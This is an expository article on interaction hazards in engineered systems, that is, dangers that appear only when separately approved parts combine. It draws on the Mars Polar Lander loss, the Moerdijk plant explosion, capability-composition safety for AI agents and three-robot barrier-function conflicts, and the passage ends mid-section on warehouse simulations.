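# Interaction hazards that checks on single components miss

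## What is a danger that exists only in the combination?

An interaction hazard is a danger that appears when certain parts of a system are combined and is absent when any of those parts is missing. Safety engineers know the problem from spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants. It has also become a practical concern for robots that share a workspace and for AI agents that share tools and messages. Much safety work examines one part at a time. An inspector may test a robot, a software update or an AI agent, correctly find nothing wrong with it and approve it, yet the danger remains because it comes from how that part interacts with others.

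The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a well-documented case. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999, apparently working normally. It turned to enter the atmosphere and lost contact with Earth as planned, but never regained it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the Mars programme for NASA, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concluded that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down while it was still about 40 metres up.

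The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust might tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore carried a magnetic sensor, which the flight software read 100 times a second. Two "touchdown" readings in a row from any one leg counted as a landing. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt made the sensors give a short false signal. In ground tests, the signal's average length ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. Since readings came 10 milliseconds apart, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two in a row, and one under 10 never did. Between those lengths, the result depended on timing. If the readings fall at random, a 16-millisecond signal would produce two in a row about six times in ten.

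The software stored the false touchdown and did nothing with it for about a minute. When the radar detected an altitude of 40 metres, it switched on the shutdown logic, which checked for a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor, and permission to act. The sensor passed its health check because the false signal had ended, but the stored touchdown remained because the code never cleared it. The engines would have stopped at once. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second, so after 40 metres of free fall in Martian gravity it would have hit the ground at roughly 22 metres per second (the square root of 13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) instead of the planned 2.4.

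The lander sent no telemetry on the way down, so no flight data confirm any of this. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other plausible causes besides the early shutdown, including loss of control and ground conditions beyond the design limits. The evidence for the shutdown comes from tests in which engineers twice deployed the legs of the lander intended for 2001 in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines. William Harwood of CBS News quoted an official as saying that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us." The board saw "little doubt" about the cause.

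### Failed parts and working parts

It is hard to say which part of the lander failed. The legs unfolded as designed. The sensors' brief signal was normal, and engineers had seen it in tests. The software is harder to judge, but its code followed all four touchdown rules in the written specification: read the sensors 100 times a second, be able to do so whether or not shutdown is enabled, mark a sensor as bad if it already shows touchdown when shutdown is enabled, and declare a landing after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor.

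The higher-level requirements for the whole system also prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. According to JPL, this rule was meant to guard against faulty sensors and possible false signals, but its wording did not mention them, and the rule was left out of the software specification. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts) therefore treats the loss as an accident without a component failure. The board wrote that the software "was not properly implemented". Both descriptions are correct, because the code met the software specification but not the system requirements, and a tester who had only the software specification would have passed it.

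Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls this a component interaction accident, in which the parts meet their individual requirements but cause harm through how they act on each other. In a component failure accident, one part breaks, or several break in succession, and engineers have familiar remedies such as spare units and wider safety margins. Those remedies do little to prevent interaction accidents. A second, identical copy of the touchdown software would have stopped the engines at the same moment, and a more reliable sensor would still have sent the false signal.

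Leveson and Thomas describe an everyday example, in which rental cars brought the ferry system of coastal Washington state to a standstill one day. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. Although the devices and the ferries both worked, the cars were stuck on the decks until enough tow trucks arrived.

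Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that accidents of this kind are growing in number and importance. Since the 1970s engineers have put computer control into nearly every system. Software allows designs so complicated, with parts so tightly coupled, that neither designers nor operators can fully predict their behavior. Software also doesn't wear out as a valve does. It causes harm when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behavior is unsafe in the plant or vehicle where it runs. Operators who once controlled a process directly now supervise automation, and they make mistakes when they misunderstand what state it is in. Leveson supports the argument with investigated accidents, including the Texas City refinery explosion. These show that such causes are real and serious, but they are weaker evidence of how fast the share of accidents with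 such causes is rising.

### Components, gates and order

Here, a component is any part that someone approves separately, such as a robot, a tool, a stored memory, a software update, or an AI agent. A component gate is a check that approves or blocks one component, or one of its actions, without examining what it does in combination with others. A joint check examines a combination of components.

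Mars Polar Lander went through both component checks and a joint check. On 16 June 1997 engineers tested a leg deployment and recorded the sensor's false signal. Two weeks later another group reviewed the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensor was absent and the group did not consider the signal. Neither check showed how the code would handle the false signal. The joint check came on 4 June 1998, when the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running. It would have been the right test, but a drawing error had led to faulty wiring, so the software received no signal from the sensors. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that touchdown now registered, but they did not unfold the legs again. JPL concluded that repeating the deployment might have exposed the flaw.

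Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists had listed a premature touchdown signal as a way to lose the mission, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. A test engineer working on the 2001 lander later found the flaw by accident, after pressing the touchdown button too early, letting go, and seeing the engines unexpectedly cut out later in the run. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored touchdown signal.

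Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A release of toxic gas from a plant is a hazard even when the wind carries the gas out to sea. For the lander, the hazard was "engines off while still well above the ground", and the loss was the crash. To identify an interaction hazard, one has to name the specific hazard first and then ask which components it needs, because removing a component can remove one hazard without making the system safe. A lander without legs is hardly safe, but it is free of the hazard in which unfolding legs cause an early shutdown.

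A hazard's interaction order is the smallest number of components that produces it. The hazard from mixing household bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner has an order of two. People use each product safely with ordinary care, but the mixture gives off chloramine gases that injure the lungs. Even a careful safety assessment of either product's contents alone will not find chloramine.

An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014 began with the same kind of hazard. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst pellets, and warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone involved believed that the liquid and the pellets could not react. Tests of the two together had correctly shown this for an earlier version of the catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted, and gas built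 up. An automatic system then closed the line to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas in the reactor system. Leveson's analysis also finds many other weaknesses, such as too few temperature sensors and operators without training in the startup, but the protective equipment worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessel.

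Fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and nothing burns if any one is missing. Firewood can sit in the open air for years without burning. A spark goes out in clean air, and also in fuel vapour that contains no oxygen. An inspector who tested every pair would therefore pass all three and still miss the fire hazard. According to Leveson and Thomas, one assumption behind traditional part-by-part analysis is that analysts can examine interactions two at a time and combine the results. Analysts can calculate some properties from single parts alone, such as the weight of a machine, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. They can't assess the danger of fire this way, which is one reason to distrust a set of separate approvals.

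Engineers also call a two-component hazard "second-order" and a three-component hazard "third-order", where the number counts the components. It doesn't mean that the hazard is minor or appears later, as "second-order effect" does in ordinary speech. Bleach and ammonia react as soon as they mix, and another second-order hazard destroyed a lander.

A hazard's interaction order depends on what gets approved as a single component. If the lander's leg assembly is one component and its flight software is another, the hazard has order two. But the software combined two decisions, to start reading the sensors early and to keep a stored touchdown without clearing it. Starting early allowed constant reading, which kept the processor load steady and avoided a problem from earlier missions. The false signal would have done no harm if the software had started reading only at 40 metres, when the signal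 would have been over, or had cleared its memory at that point. For someone who approves the two decisions separately, the hazard has order three, made up of the leg signal, the early reading and the uncleared memory.

### Coincidences and spreading faults

Two faults that happen to coincide can look much like an interaction hazard. This could have happened on the lander, which had a backup for its command receiver. The software was supposed to switch to the backup when no command had arrived for a set time, but after landing, the countdown would start only once a first command had come in. If the main receiver had died during the descent, no command could have arrived, so the countdown would never have started and the backup would have stayed idle. In most cases, a timed sequence would have made the switch some days later. This failure requires both a dead receiver and a faulty countdown,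 and each of those is already a defect. A test of the software alone, with a simulated dead receiver, would have found the faulty countdown. JPL found that the tests had always sent the lander a command after touchdown, so they never covered this case.

When faults are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two units that each fail once in 1,000 missions fail together about once in a million, and improving either unit lowers the figure further. The lander had no such protection from early shutdown. The legs unfold and the software runs on every landing, so the dangerous combination was part of the normal plan. The board thought it "almost a certainty" that at least one leg had produced a signal long enough to count.

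A single fault that spreads is a different kind of hazard because it starts with a broken part. In 2013 lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on two aircraft within two weeks, although the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to direct the smoke from such an event outside, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move and the smoke stayed in. None of this would have happened if the battery had met its specification, whereas the lander had no broken part. Leveson and Thomas still class the battery case as a flaw of system design, reasonably, because the smoke system depended on power that a battery fault would cut off. The valves would have passed a test on a working power supply.

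## Why does approving every part not approve the whole?

Approving each part separately is not enough when the danger of each part doesn't determine the danger of the combination. For a given hazard, let H(S) be 1 if the set of components S is unsafe, meaning that it produces the hazard, and 0 if it is safe. H(1) is the value for component 1 alone, H(12) for components 1 and 2 together, and H(none) for neither. For bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner, H(12) is 1, while H(1), H(2) and H(none) are all 0.

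The pairwise interaction term compares the effect of a pair with the effects of its members:

H(12) − H(1) − H(2) + H(none)

Component 1 alone changes the danger by H(1) − H(none), and component 2 alone changes it by H(2) − H(none). Subtracting both from the pair's change, H(12) − H(none), gives the formula above. For bleach and ammonia, the formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so all of the danger comes from mixing them.

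The three-way term also takes out whatever the pairs contribute:

H(123) − H(12) − H(13) − H(23) + H(1) + H(2) + H(3) − H(none)

Subtracting all three pairs removes the effect of each single component one time too many, so the formula adds that effect back. Mathematicians call this inclusion-exclusion. Rommens, Traversa and colleagues (2026) use it in *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* to work out how many parts of a network act jointly.

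The table shows H for all eight combinations of three components under four hazards, with the three-way term in the bottom row.

| Components present | Sign in the term | Only all three together are unsafe | Any two are unsafe | Any one is unsafe | 1 is unsafe unless 3 is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | − | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | + | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | + | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | + | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
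| 1, 2 | − | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | − | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | − | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | + | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Three-way term** | | **1** | **−2** | **1** | **0** |

Fire is a hazard that needs fuel, oxygen and a spark together. The interaction term for every pair is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, and the three-way term is 1.

### Minimal unsafe sets

A non-zero term can occur without an interaction hazard. Suppose two gas canisters both leak, and either one alone makes a room unsafe. The pair term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, but putting the canisters together creates no new danger, and an inspector who examined each one alone would reject both. The term is negative because H records only whether the room is unsafe, so adding the second canister doesn't change H.

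Researchers who explain the predictions of AI models often use signed pair scores of this kind. They read a positive score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, according to *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026). "Redundancy" describes the two canisters well. With three components, though, the sign does not reliably distinguish synergy from redundancy. Three leaking canisters give +1, which is also the value for fire. A hazard that any two of the three components can produce gives −2. Rommens and colleagues get the same −2 for a network node that switches on when any one of three pairs of neighbours is on, although no rule in the network involves all three neighbours. The −2 only corrects for overlap, because the three pair terms of 1 add up to 3 and H cannot exceed 1.

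A three-way term of 0 can also be misleading. *Hypergraph Pattern Machine* (2026) gives an example that matches the last column of the table, where component 1 is dangerous, component 2 makes no difference, and component 3 is a guard that removes the danger. The three-way term is 0, but taking the guard out of the full set makes a safe system unsafe.

Averaging can hide effects too. Aghilar and colleagues study a system whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If the third input varies at random, the output averages one half whatever the other two inputs are. Some standard scores are then zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, scoring each pair plus or minus one quarter, although no pair has any effect by itself.

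Minimal unsafe sets are therefore more useful for safety work than scores. A minimal unsafe set is a set of components that is unsafe together and becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Fire has one such set, with three members. The hazard that any two of the three components can produce has three sets of two, and each canister is a set of one. A set of one is an ordinary defect, which a component gate can catch. An interaction hazard is an unsafe set of two or more components whose smaller selections are all safe. Its interaction term is always 1, because every smaller combination contributes a zero, but the three canisters show that a term of 1 can also occur without an interaction hazard.

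Rommens and colleagues define "interaction order" as the size of the largest set of components with a non-zero term. For the hazard that any two components can produce, the interaction order is three. A safety inspector needs the size of the smallest set that can cause the harm, which is two.

### Spera's theorem

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. His model is a network whose nodes are capabilities, which are things a system can do, such as search for flights or read a customer's profile. Each rule connects a set of capabilities, its preconditions, to another set, its results, and fires only when all its preconditions are present. Once a system has a capability, it keeps it. The closure of a starting set is everything the system can reach from it by firing rules, and the set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

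A short algorithm computes the closure:

1. Give every rule a counter equal to its number of preconditions, and put the starting capabilities on a to-do list.
2. Take one capability off the list, and subtract one from the counter of every rule that requires it.
3. When a counter reaches zero, fire that rule and add any new capabilities to the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty, then look for forbidden capabilities among those reached.

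Each capability goes on the list at most once, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

Spera illustrates the method with an example of booking a trip to Paris, which involves twelve capabilities and eight rules, three of which matter here. Understanding the customer's request allows the system to search for flights, search for hotels and run a visa check. The customer's profile, flight search and hotel search together allow it to find the best price. The best price and the visa check together allow it to book a flight.

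Suppose the company forbids its agents to book flights. One agent can understand requests but has no access to profiles. It can reach both searches, so the counter on the price rule falls from three only to one. Another agent has only the profile, so its counter falls from three to two. Each agent is safe on its own. If they pool their capabilities, the counter reaches zero and the price rule fires, followed by the booking rule.

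Spera's proof uses only three nodes, u1, u2 and a forbidden capability f, and one rule, that u1 and u2 together give f. A system that starts with either u1 or u2 alone reaches nothing new, but one that starts with both reaches f. This is enough to prove that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. In the notation above, this is the bleach and ammonia example.

He also describes the failure as "invisible to pairwise graph models", but a test of the pair would reveal it. In these graphs, an arrow from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v, so they cannot represent a joint precondition. Anything a combined set can reach in such a graph, some single member can reach by itself, so the union of two safe sets is always safe. A tester who gave u1 and u2 to the same system would see f at once. Spera writes that the failure takes exactly three capabilities, but he is counting f itself, so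 the hazard has an interaction order of two.

The limit also disappears if the diagram may contain richer rules. Spera grants that one can add an artificial node for "u1 and u2". Rommens and colleagues prove more generally that a graph can reproduce the behavior of any such network if each node may combine its inputs in any way. They also prove that the number of variables that must act jointly is the same in every exact description. Redrawing a system as a different kind of diagram therefore does not change its hazards, provided the components stay the same.

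Pair tests do fail on the larger example. With flight booking forbidden, the Paris rules have five minimal unsafe sets:

- flight booking itself;
- the best price and the visa check;
- the best price and the understanding of requests;
- the understanding of requests and the profile;
- the profile, flight search, hotel search and the visa check.

Any three members of the last set are safe together. An inspector who tested every pair and every trio would still miss it.

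Spera shows that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain at least one minimal unsafe set, so a complete list of these sets would make joint checks simple.

### The limits of the model

The theorem is correct but, as Spera writes, the effect is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians knew it from rule systems they analyzed in 1976, and security researchers have long studied attackers who gain new privileges by combining harmless ones. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents that acquire tools and work together.

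He also measured how often joint preconditions occur. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. An automatic rule identified most of these cases, and the same team processed both benchmarks. Results for two more benchmarks were still pending.

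Even if the figure is exactly right, it does not measure danger. For example, finding the best price for a trip requires both a flight search and a hotel search, a joint precondition that harms nobody. Spera notes that the results do not show that any safety incident occurred. He also tested an ordinary workflow planner on records in which parallel steps finished at different times. In 38.2% of the cases with joint preconditions, the planner started a step before everything that step needed was ready. This is a planner fault, but it is not a hazard either. The figures show that the structure behind interaction hazards is common. Finding out how often it causes harm requires experiments that combine approved parts and measure the harm.

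A more serious limit is that an added part can never remove a danger in this model. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, states this assumption explicitly. Real systems violate it because they contain guards. One line of code that cleared the stored touchdown signal would have protected Mars Polar Lander from the early engine shutdown, and removing that line from the protected software would bring the hazard back. An engineer can work around the problem by entering "no approval step" or "signal not cleared" as if it were a capability, but only after noticing that the guard matters.

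Guards also make minimal unsafe sets harder to find. Suppose either of two safety devices makes a dangerous machine safe, but the devices block each other when used together. The full set is unsafe, and removing any one of the three parts makes it safe, but the set is not minimal because the machine alone is unsafe. When guards are present, an inspector has to check every smaller set, not just those with one part removed.

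### Which problem is hard?

Spera's Theorem 9.4 concerns the effort of finding minimal unsafe sets. It states that deciding whether one given set is minimal and unsafe is "coNP-complete", which would place it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This appears to be wrong. In his model, anyone can check a set B directly:

1. Compute the closure of B and confirm that it contains a forbidden capability.
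2. Remove one member of B, compute the closure of the rest, and confirm that it contains none.
3. Put that member back and do the same for each of the others.

Checking a set of 20 capabilities takes 21 fast closure computations. Removing one member at a time is sufficient because, in a model without guards, if each resulting set is safe, every smaller one is too. Spera's proof already lists the two ways a set can fail this check: its closure reaches nothing forbidden, or it stays unsafe after losing some member. If the theorem were true, this fast method would prove that P equals NP, a major open question in computer science.

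The error seems to come from the problem Spera started from. A "transversal" is a choice of items that includes at least one from every group, such as a delegation with a member from every committee. It is minimal if removing any delegate would leave some committee without one. Checking whether a given delegation is a minimal transversal is easy, because it only requires confirming that every committee has a delegate and that every delegate is the only one from some committee. Spera treats this check as hard and cites work by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. Their survey, *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI*, describes a different question as unresolved, which is whether a given list contains all the minimal transversals. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), a follow-up to Spera's paper, repeats his claim that the check is hard.

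Database designers use rules of the same form, in which one set of columns determines another, as a student number determines a name and an email address. Nakos, Ngo and Tsourakakis explain in *Targeted Least Cardinality Candidate Key for Relational Databases* that computing a set's closure, meaning everything the set determines, takes linear time, but finding the smallest set whose closure contains a chosen target is NP-hard. For safety, this means that checking a suspected combination is quick, but finding the smallest dangerous one can take a very long time. Listing every minimal unsafe set can take even longer, since a forbidden result that needs 20 steps, with two interchangeable tools for each, has more than a million of them.

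Another of the paper's theorems, Theorem 8.4, fails on the paper's own smallest example. It states that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so that a new one adds less to a large set than to a small one. In the example, u2 adds only itself to the closure when there are no other capabilities, but adds both itself and f when u1 is already present. A joint precondition produces such rising returns, so the theorem cannot hold in general for the systems the paper studies. Spera relies on it for a guarantee about a simple method of choosing new capabilities. The proof about unsafe unions does not depend on either faulty theorem.

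### When separate approvals are enough

Checks on single components allow any combination of approved parts, which is correct if each hazard depends on only one part. For example, a frayed power cable can give someone a shock in any machine, so an inspector can find the hazard by examining the cable alone. In such cases, every minimal unsafe set (a hazardous set of parts that becomes safe if any part is removed) has one member.

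Separate checks can also cover hazards that involve several parts if engineers first write down what each part needs from the others. This document, called an assume-guarantee contract, states an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee that the part must keep whenever the assumption holds. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) gives the simple example of a component that divides one number by another and assumes that the divisor is never zero. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a contract for an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorized limit.

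Two parts are safe together if the first keeps the system safe under some assumption and the second always makes that assumption true. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes this as the simplest rule of its kind and reports that it has proved quite useful for checking safety properties.

Suppose an engineer connects the divider to a sensor that sometimes reads zero. Both parts may satisfy their contracts, since the divider's contract guarantees nothing if it receives a zero. Someone can find the gap by comparing the contracts and noticing an assumption that no other part guarantees. This comparison is a joint check, even though it happens on paper. It would also catch the problem in Spera's example. A component with u1 can guarantee that it never reaches f only by assuming that nothing else supplies u2, but the other component does supply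 it.

Assumptions that depend on each other need more care. For example, two robots might share a corridor, each required to keep to its own side as long as the other does. If both cross over at the same moment, neither has violated its requirement, because neither requirement applied. Requirements that refer to time solve this problem. Each robot must stay on its side at the next step if the other has stayed on its own side at every step so far. If both start on their own sides, both must stay there at the first step, and therefore at the second, and so on.

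Engineers use this kind of reasoning on real designs. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) describes a tool called AGREE, in which each part must keep its guarantees as long as its assumptions have always been true. AGREE then uses the guarantees of some parts to prove the assumptions of others. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) proves that its rules for combining contracts are sound. Continuous time has no next step to reason about, and *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that circular reasoning can fail for some irregular equations of motion, so its contracts are designed to avoid it.

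Contracts save work when a part changes. If the new version meets the old contract, nobody has to test the whole system again, because the earlier comparison of contracts still holds. At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, operators relied on old tests of the catalyst after its composition had changed. A contract guaranteeing that the catalyst "does not react with ethylbenzene" would have required a fresh test of each new composition. The test would have combined two substances, but the catalyst's supplier could have run it without the plant.

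AI agents are harder to cover with a guarantee because it has to hold for everything the agent might do, and a language model can respond to the same request in different ways. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying such agents, reports that no study offers a general way to verify arbitrary systems of several agents part by part. It also lists contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge.

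### Would a better specification have been enough?

One objection is that a missed hazard only shows that someone specified the component check badly. The Mars Polar Lander case partly supports this. If the software specification had included the missing rule about when to use the touchdown sensors, a reviewer could have rejected the code without examining the lander's legs.

But the rule made sense only because unfolding legs might produce a false signal, so whoever wrote it into the software requirements had already done a joint check by considering the legs and the software together. Rommens and colleagues describe a similar shift in their networks, where simplifying the diagram moves information about groups from the diagram into the rules.

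Component gates also have a limit that no specification can remove, because each gate approves or blocks a part regardless of what the part later joins. In the fire example, seven of the eight combinations of spark, fuel and oxygen are safe. If the gates approve all three components, they allow the fire. If they block the spark, they prevent the fire but also rule out three safe combinations: the spark alone, the spark with fuel, and the spark with oxygen. Blocking fuel or oxygen instead would also rule out three safe combinations. No set of separate approvals allows all seven safe combinations and stops the eighth.

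Sometimes a restriction is worth having even though it blocks harmless actions. Petrol stations ban naked flames, including many that would never have met fuel vapour, and drivers lose little. In other cases, a designer can change the system so that the hazard depends on one part. Suppose two AI agents may each refund up to $100 on an order, and a customer who paid $150 asks each for $100. Both agents keep to their limits, but the company refunds $200. Lowering both limits to $75 would prevent this, but it would also block a legitimate refund of $100. A payment service that tracks total refunds for each order and refuses anything above the price prevents the loss without blocking that refund. An inspector can then check the service alone, provided someone has confirmed that every refund in the system passes through it.

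## What can go wrong among three robots that cannot go wrong between two?

Three robots can get into positions where two of them will come too close no matter what all three do, even though any two could have avoided each other without the third. This hazard has an interaction order of three because it needs all three robots, just as fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so checking every pair misses it.

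Engineers nevertheless tend to guarantee safety one pair at a time. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard control methods generally give rigorous guarantees for only a single safety constraint, such as the distance between two vehicles. Similarly, the onboard collision-avoidance system for airliners, TCAS, and its successor, ACAS X, work on the assumption that no more than two aircraft are involved in any one emergency. Air traffic planning normally makes that true, but air taxis and delivery drones may fly in much denser traffic.

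### Keeping two robots apart

One method, reachability analysis, works backwards from the collision. Engineers define a danger zone, such as all positions in which two vehicles are closer than a set distance. They then compute every state from which one vehicle can force the pair into that zone, whatever the other does. A state includes positions and headings, and speeds if they vary. A vehicle can move freely outside this "backward reachable set", but at its edge it must take the best evasive action, which the same calculation supplies. It can then stay out of the danger zone indefinitely, even if the other vehicle chases it.

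The calculation grows very quickly with the number of vehicles. For two vehicles moving across a plane at constant speed, it needs two numbers for their relative position and one for their relative heading. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, compared their method with a standard solver that used 101 values for each of these numbers, or about a million grid points. Three vehicles have nine numbers for position and heading, which would take about 10¹⁸ points at the same resolution. Describing two of the vehicles relative to the third leaves six numbers but still takes about a trillion points. Engineers therefore usually compute the unsafe sets for pairs of vehicles and treat any state outside all of them as safe.

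A barrier function gives the same kind of answer with a formula. It is a number computed from the robots' state, and its sign shows whether they can still keep a safety limit. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use a barrier based on braking:

h = √(2A(d − D)) + (rate of change of d)

- d is the current distance between the two robots.
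- D is the keep-out distance, the closest they may come.
- A is the braking available to the pair, meaning how quickly the two together can reduce the speed at which they approach. If each can brake at 1 m/s², A is 2 m/s².
- The rate of change of d is negative when the robots approach each other. If the gap shrinks by half a metre every second, the rate is −0.5 m/s.

The formula comes from stopping distances. Two robots that approach each other at speed v and brake at A need v²/(2A) metres to stop approaching, and they have d − D metres available. The maximum safe closing speed is therefore √(2A(d − D)), and h is this limit minus the actual closing speed. If d − D = 0.5 m and A = 2 m/s², the limit is about 1.4 m/s.

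Engineers use the barrier in a safety filter, a program that corrects a robot's commands before the motors carry them out. In Wu and colleagues' filter, h may fall no faster than h³ times a constant the designer chooses, so it can drop quickly when there is plenty of room but hardly at all near zero. The filter looks for the command closest to the robot's intended one that obeys this rule for every neighbour, and the two robots in a pair share the required braking. For a robot and a person, A is the robot's braking minus the person's greatest possible acceleration towards it.

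Wu and colleagues prove that an acceptable command always exists for any single neighbour while the robots are farther apart than D and h is zero or more, provided the filter doesn't assume stronger brakes than the robot has. The proof treats each constraint separately, so it doesn't establish whether one command can satisfy two constraints.

### Three safe pairs and no safe move

Wu and colleagues also prove that three robots can be unable to avoid a violation while all three pairwise barriers are positive. For example, suppose each robot can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² along each of two axes, forwards-backwards and sideways. The keep-out distance is 1 metre. One robot stands still in the middle. The other two approach it at 0.5 m/s, one from the left and one from the right, and each is 1.083 metres away from it.

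| Pair | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Barrier h (m/s) | Closest approach if the third robot were absent and both braked fully (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and middle | 1.083 | 0.5 | 0.077 | 1.021 |
| Middle and right | 1.083 | 0.5 | 0.077 | 1.021 |
| Left and right | 2.167 | 1.0 | 1.160 | 1.917 |

For the left and middle robots, the barrier is √(2 × 2 × 0.083) − 0.5, or 0.577 − 0.5. If they were alone, the left robot would brake while the middle one accelerated away from it. Their closing speed would fall by 2 m/s every second and reach zero after the gap had shrunk by 0.063 metres, leaving them 1.021 metres apart.

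With all three present, the middle robot has no safe move. If it stays still, each outer robot needs 0.125 metres to stop with its own brakes alone, but only 0.083 metres is available. If the middle robot moves right, away from the left robot, it accelerates towards the right one as fast as the right one brakes. The gap between the middle and right robots therefore keeps shrinking at 0.5 m/s and falls below 1 metre after a sixth of a second.

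Swerving does not help either. Even with full braking, each outer robot travels 0.125 metres during the first half-second, so by then they are at most 1.917 metres apart along their line of travel. If the middle robot is still between them, it is at most half that distance, or 0.958 metres, from the nearer one along that line. Each robot can move at most 0.125 metres sideways in that time, so two robots swerving in opposite directions add at most 0.25 metres of sideways separation. By Pythagoras, the closer pair is then at most √(0.958² + 0.25²), or about 0.99 metres, apart. If the middle robot instead tried to pass one of the others, it would come within 0.25 metres of it.

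This argument limits where the robots can be, so it applies to any controller, including one that commands all three robots and plans perfectly. The unavoidable violation is small, about one centimetre when the keep-out distance is one metre, and the robots need not touch. In an aisle too narrow for swerving, the violation would be about four centimetres.

This happens because each pair's barrier assumes the middle robot's full braking. Both barriers use A = 2, which includes 1 m/s² from the middle robot, but the left pair needs that acceleration to the right and the right pair needs it to the left. With the designer's constant set to 1, the filter's rule requires the middle robot to accelerate at about 0.87 m/s² in both directions at the start. This is a conflict, meaning that the robot can meet each safety constraint alone but no available action meets all of them.

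In these positions and at these speeds, the three robots are unsafe together, even though no robot is faulty and the pairwise calculations are correct. They form a minimal unsafe set, because removing any one of them leaves a pair that can stay apart.

### Why assuming weaker brakes is not enough

One remedy is to assume less braking than the robots really have, which leaves some in reserve for a third robot, but the same problem returns with a fourth. If the filter assumes only half the braking for each pair, A falls from 2 to 1, and the permitted closing speed at any distance falls by about 29%. The barriers between the middle robot and its neighbours would then have been negative, so the filter would not have treated the starting position as safe.

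Suppose four robots are in a row, 1.025 metres apart, and every gap is closing at 0.2 m/s. With the halved braking, the barrier for each neighbouring pair is √(2 × 1 × 0.025) − 0.2, or about 0.024, still positive. The row is 3.075 metres long and can shrink by only 0.075 metres before its average gap falls below 1 metre. Its two ends are approaching each other at 0.6 m/s.

Only the two end robots can slow the row's shrinking, because an inner robot can widen one gap only by narrowing the next. The end robots' real braking totals 2 m/s², so the row shrinks by another 0.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.09 metres before they can stop it. At least one gap therefore falls to 0.995 metres or less, and swerving can raise that to only 0.999 metres. The violation is tiny, but the filter had classified this position as safe.

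Wu and colleagues prove that if each pair counts on a fraction θ of the real braking, the problem can occur in any row of more than 1 + 1/θ robots. The smallest such row has three robots if pairs count on full braking, four if they count on half, and twelve if they count on a tenth. A longer row has more closing gaps, but only two robots' braking can keep the row from shrinking, however long it is.

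A designer who knew the team's size could choose θ to match. For 32 robots, the designer could rule out this problem by counting on no more than 1/31 of the real braking, which would cut the permitted closing speed to about 18% of the original. The robots would then spend much of their time moving slowly past each other, and the proof does not guarantee that this would prevent every other kind of conflict.

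### Conflicts in a simulated warehouse

The proof shows that such states exist, but not how often robots reach them. Wu and colleagues' simulations give some indication. The simulated warehouse was 12 by 12 metres and held two drones, four carriers, two rovers and four people who walked at up to 0.8 m/s and ignored the robots. Each run lasted 40 seconds, with 100 runs per scenario. Their filter, OntoCBF, uses a written description of the robots and their loads to work out which keep-out distances apply.

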